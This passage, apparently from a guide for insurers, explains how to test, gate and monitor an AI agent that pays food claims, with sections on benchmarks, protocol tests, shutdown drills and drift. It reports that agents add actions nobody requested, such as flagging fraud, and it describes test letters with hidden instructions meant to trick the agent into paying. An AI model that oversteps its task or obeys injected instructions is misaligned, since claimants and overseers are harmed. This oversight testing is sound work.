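Testing each step separately isn't enough either. If a claim passes through seven steps and each succeeds 98% of the time, all seven succeed 87% of the time (0.98⁷), provided the failures are independent. The figure could be as high as 98% if the same difficult claims fail at every step, or as low as 86% if every failure affects a different claim. To reach 99.5% for the whole chain with independent failures, each step would have to succeed 99.93% of the time. Showing that would take about 4,200 test claims per step without a failure, compared with 600 for testing the whole chain directly.

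### Why escalated claims give the wrong error rate

The agent's error rate can be misleading if an insurer calculates it only from escalated claims, which are convenient to use because reviewers already see them. In this invented example, two agents each handle 1,000 claims and escalate 150 of them.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals among 150 escalated claims | 30 (20%) | 15 (10%) |
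| Wrong decisions among 850 automated claims | 17 (2%) | 85 (10%) |

Agent B makes five times as many unreviewed errors as agent A because it is bad at recognising which claims are doubtful. It looks twice as accurate when only escalated claims are compared, because agent A escalates the doubtful ones.

The insurer can measure the second row only by drawing a random sample of automated claims and having people decide them without seeing the agent's answer. The reserve staff described earlier could do this.

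If the insurer samples some claims more heavily than others, it has to weight the results to estimate the overall error rate. Suppose it checks 70 of the 700 automated payments below AUD 450 and finds one error. It also checks 75 of the 150 payments between AUD 450 and AUD 500, where it suspects padding, and finds 12 errors. The raw error rate is 13 in 145, or 9%. But each error in the first group represents ten payments and each error in the second represents two, so the weighted estimate is 34 wrong payments in 850, or 4%.

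### What benchmarks show about reliability

Public benchmarks can help an insurer choose a model to test. The best-known family of benchmarks for agents that must follow company policy is τ-bench, from Sierra, which sells customer service agents. A simulated customer makes a request, the agent consults the policy and uses tools, and code checks the final state of a database.

The benchmark's distinctive measure is pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at the same task. Researchers estimate it from *n* trials of which *c* succeed, as *CAST* (2026) does:

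pass^k = ways to choose *k* of the *c* successes ÷ ways to choose *k* of the *n* trials

An agent that succeeds in three of four trials scores 75% for one attempt, 50% for two (3 ÷ 6) and zero for four.

The older tasks have become easy. LLM Stats' score tracker, *Tau2 Telecom*, lists Claude Opus 4.6 at 99.3% on telephone and internet support. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) introduced a harder test that is closer to claims work, in which the agent serves bank customers and has to find the relevant rules in about 700 documents. The table combines results from Sierra's *τ-knowledge* with newer ones from the *τ³-Banking Benchmark* by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. The two sources may have used different test settings.

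| Model | Succeeds on one attempt | Succeeds on all four | Tested by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% | Sierra |
| GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% | Sierra |
| Grok 4.6 | 50.7% | – | Artificial Analysis |
| Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | – | Artificial Analysis |

If GPT-5.5's attempts were independent, it would succeed four times in a row on 2% of tasks (0.374⁴). The actual figure is ten times higher, so the model consistently solves some tasks and fails others. An insurer can therefore look for the kinds of claim that an agent gets right every time and escalate the rest.

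In Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, the best model at launch succeeded on only about 40% of tasks even with exactly the documents it needed. Sierra also found that many models take the right actions and then add others that nobody requested, such as filing a fraud dispute when the customer only needed a new card. On a food claim, the equivalent would be paying the AUD 400 and also marking the household for fraud.

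In September 2026, Artificial Analysis replaced the banking test in its main index with AutomationBench-AA, a set of 657 office workflows with business rules that agents must not break. GPT-6 Astra completed every objective without breaking a rule in 41.6% of the workflows, Claude Fable 5.1 in 32.1% and Claude Opus 5 in 28.3%.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran 15 models five times on each task in τ-bench and a general assistant benchmark. They also reworded the instructions and made tools fail at random. They found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy over two years of new models. Most models coped well with failed tools, but many did worse when instructions were reworded. On the customer service tasks, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds.

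An insurer can use their measure of consistency. If an agent succeeds on a share *s* of repeated runs of one claim, its score for that claim is (2*s* − 1)². Five successes in five runs give a score of 1, and four in five give 0.36. Five failures also give 1, so the insurer has to measure accuracy as well.

Fewer tests are specific to insurance. Artificial Analysis' *MLCR-AA* measures how well models combine facts from long, fragmented medical records, as claims staff must. Claude Fable 5.2 has the best pass rate, at 43.9%. *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments* (2026) covers the decision to insure, not claims. *InsClaimBench* covers claims but gives models no tools. It includes a test of whether a model pays the right amount after one fact in the file changes. Even when a model had paid the original claim correctly and judged every changed rule correctly, it got the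 new amount wrong in 8.69% to 18.89% of cases. An insurer's own test should therefore include pairs of claims that differ in one fact.

These benchmarks leave out much of what matters in claims:

- **Real claimants.** *τ-bench* uses a language model as the customer, and *Lost in Simulation* (2026) argues that such simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people.
- **Dishonest ones.** Most tasks reward the agent for completing a legitimate request. *FraudBench* (2026) is an exception, in which a caller tries to defraud a bank and the right response may be to refuse or escalate.
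- **Telephone calls.** In tests by Sierra, text agents that reason before answering succeeded about 85% of the time, but voice agents managed only 26% to 38% with background noise and interruptions. A household phoning from a damaged house may be hard to hear.
- **Change after launch.** *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI can build a customer service agent, stops when the agent is submitted and leaves later maintenance to future work.

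The answer keys can be wrong too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. Test questions can also leak. In December 2025, Princeton withdrew one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* leaderboard because the agent's instructions contained examples from the test. A model with a high score is worth testing on the insurer's own claims, but the score can't replace that test.

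### Testing the protocol itself

The protocol can fail even if the agent is accurate. A trigger may never fire, or the person who can order a shutdown may not answer the phone. The insurer can test these parts of the protocol directly. The targets below are illustrative.

| Test | What the insurer does | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Feeds in 60 faulty claims, ten for each of six escalation triggers | All 60 reach a person |
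| Forged documents | Submits altered invoices, generated photographs and letters with hidden instructions to the agent | No payment beyond the limits, and no false finding in the file |
| Supplier outage | Cuts off the model without warning the claims team | Fixed rules start within an hour, and no claim is lost or paid twice |
| Full queue | Sends 1,250 escalations to a team that can review 195 | Urgent claims come first, and nothing refuses a claim for lack of time |
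| Timed shutdown | Calls the on-call manager on a Saturday night | Access ends within 5 minutes, and a list of unconfirmed actions exists within 30 |

By the same arithmetic as before, no misses in 60 planted claims puts the overall miss rate below about 5%. Ten claims per trigger are too few to estimate the miss rate for any single trigger well, so the insurer should test the most important triggers with more claims.

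Testers should not test a hard stop only through the agent, because an agent that works properly may never attempt a forbidden payment. They should also send the payment system an order for AUD 5,000 under the agent's credentials and confirm that the system rejects it. This shows that the limit holds even if a forged letter tricks the agent into attempting a forbidden payment. Testers should also replace their forged letters regularly, since real fraudsters will learn what works.

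The insurer should run the longest and most destructive tests on a copy of its systems. The simulated outage should last at least 12 hours, because a short one can miss most of the payment faults described earlier. The queue test needs real reviewers for at least an hour, because simulated reviewers can't show whether real ones would start skipping the photographs.

A shutdown drill in the live system causes little disruption if the insurer chooses a quiet period and has staff ready. Timing should start when somebody notices the problem, not when the manager joins the call. If the agent pays out AUD 100,000 over an eight-hour day, it could pay out up to AUD 7,300 more during a shutdown that takes 40 minutes instead of five.

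### A sample gate

Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum reliability thresholds before an agent leaves a pilot. The gate below sets such thresholds for an agent that pays food claims in full, up to AUD 500, for a random 20% of eligible households. It determines whether the agent may pay these claims for all eligible households. The numbers are illustrative, and the insurer should set its own before it sees any results.

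| Measure | Widen | Hold | Withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong payments in 400 random automated claims | 0–8 | 9–22 | 23 or more |
| Payments that broke a hard stop, or duplicates | None | – | Any |
| Planted faulty claims that reached a person, of 60 | 60 | 54–59 | 53 or fewer |
| Planted errors that reviewers caught, of 50 | 40 or more | 30–39 | Fewer than 30 |
| Share of reviewers' time in use | Below 85% | 85–95% | Above 95% |
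| Withdrawn claims, compared with the staff-handled group | Less than 1 point more | 1–2 points more | Over 2 points more |
| Shutdown drill | Both targets met | One missed | Agent could still act afterwards |

The agent gains authority only if every result falls in the "widen" column, and it loses authority if any result falls in the "withdraw" column. The first row is based on the 3.75% threshold for mistaken payments. Eight errors in 400 put the upper bound on the true error rate at about 3.6%, just below the threshold. If the true rate were 3.75%, 23 or more errors would occur only about 3% of the time, so a count that high is strong evidence that the true rate is above the threshold.

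During a hold, the agent keeps its current share while the insurer looks for the cause. The next attempt needs a fresh sample. After two failed attempts, the insurer should treat the agent as unready instead of trying until it passes. After a withdrawal, the agent again needs approval for every action.

The head of claims can propose a wider role for the agent, but the chief risk officer should confirm the evidence independently, and the executive who answers to the board for claims should sign the decision. That executive accepted the assumed cost of a wrong refusal, on which the thresholds depend. The team that built the agent supplies the data, but neither it nor the vendor signs. Any one of the three signatories, or the manager on call, can withdraw the agent's authority without the others' agreement.

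This gate does not cover refusals. To let the agent issue them, the insurer would need a separate gate with a 0.5% threshold and, in many places, a change in the law.

### Drift and changes of model

Passing a test before scaling is evidence of how the agent performs with the claims, prices, policy wording and model in use at the time. Any of these can change even if nobody modifies the agent, and the error rate can then gradually rise.

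The insurer can keep checking a small random sample. Suppose people review 20 automated food payments a day, at a cost of AUD 240, and normally find that 1% are wrong. They would then expect two errors in ten working days. If they investigate whenever they find seven or more in that time, a false alarm occurs in fewer than one ten-day period in 200. If the true error rate rises to 4%, they have about a 69% chance of detecting the rise within the first full period. Detecting a smaller rise takes longer or needs a larger sample.

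Other signals need no human review. Code can plot the escalation rate, the average payment, the number of document requests and the share of claims just below the limit. A sudden change in one of them doesn't necessarily mean that decisions have got worse. The escalation rate should rise after a storm, for instance.

Allianz reports that its management dashboards compare its AI's outputs with actual claim outcomes to detect deviations early. This is sensible, though the company doesn't publish what the dashboards show. The comparison is most informative when the outcome comes from an independent review, an appeal or an audit. If the software pays a claim on its own, its output is the outcome, so the two match even when the decision is wrong. If a handler decides after seeing the recommendation, agreement partly reflects the recommendation's influence.

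Before changing models, the insurer should compare the old and new versions on the same claims, for example a fixed set of 1,000 with carefully agreed answers. If the new model corrects 30 of the old one's errors and makes 18 new ones, accuracy rises by 1.2 percentage points, but somebody should still read all 18 before release. If 15 of them are storm damage claims wrongly refused because a photograph shows an old stain, the new model is worse for those households despite its higher overall accuracy.

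Which tests the agent has to repeat depends on the change. A corrected letter template may need only a replay of closed claims. A new policy wording has no closed claims yet, so it needs a replay with claims written for it. A new model should go through replay, shadow running and human approval again before it acts alone.

Suppliers can also change a model without changing its name. Each morning, a script can run the same 20 claims through the agent several times and alert the team if the answers shift from their usual pattern. The insurer should also keep the larger test set out of the agent's instructions and examples. It should replace perhaps a fifth of that set with recent claims every quarter, or it will end up testing the agent on last year's wording and prices.
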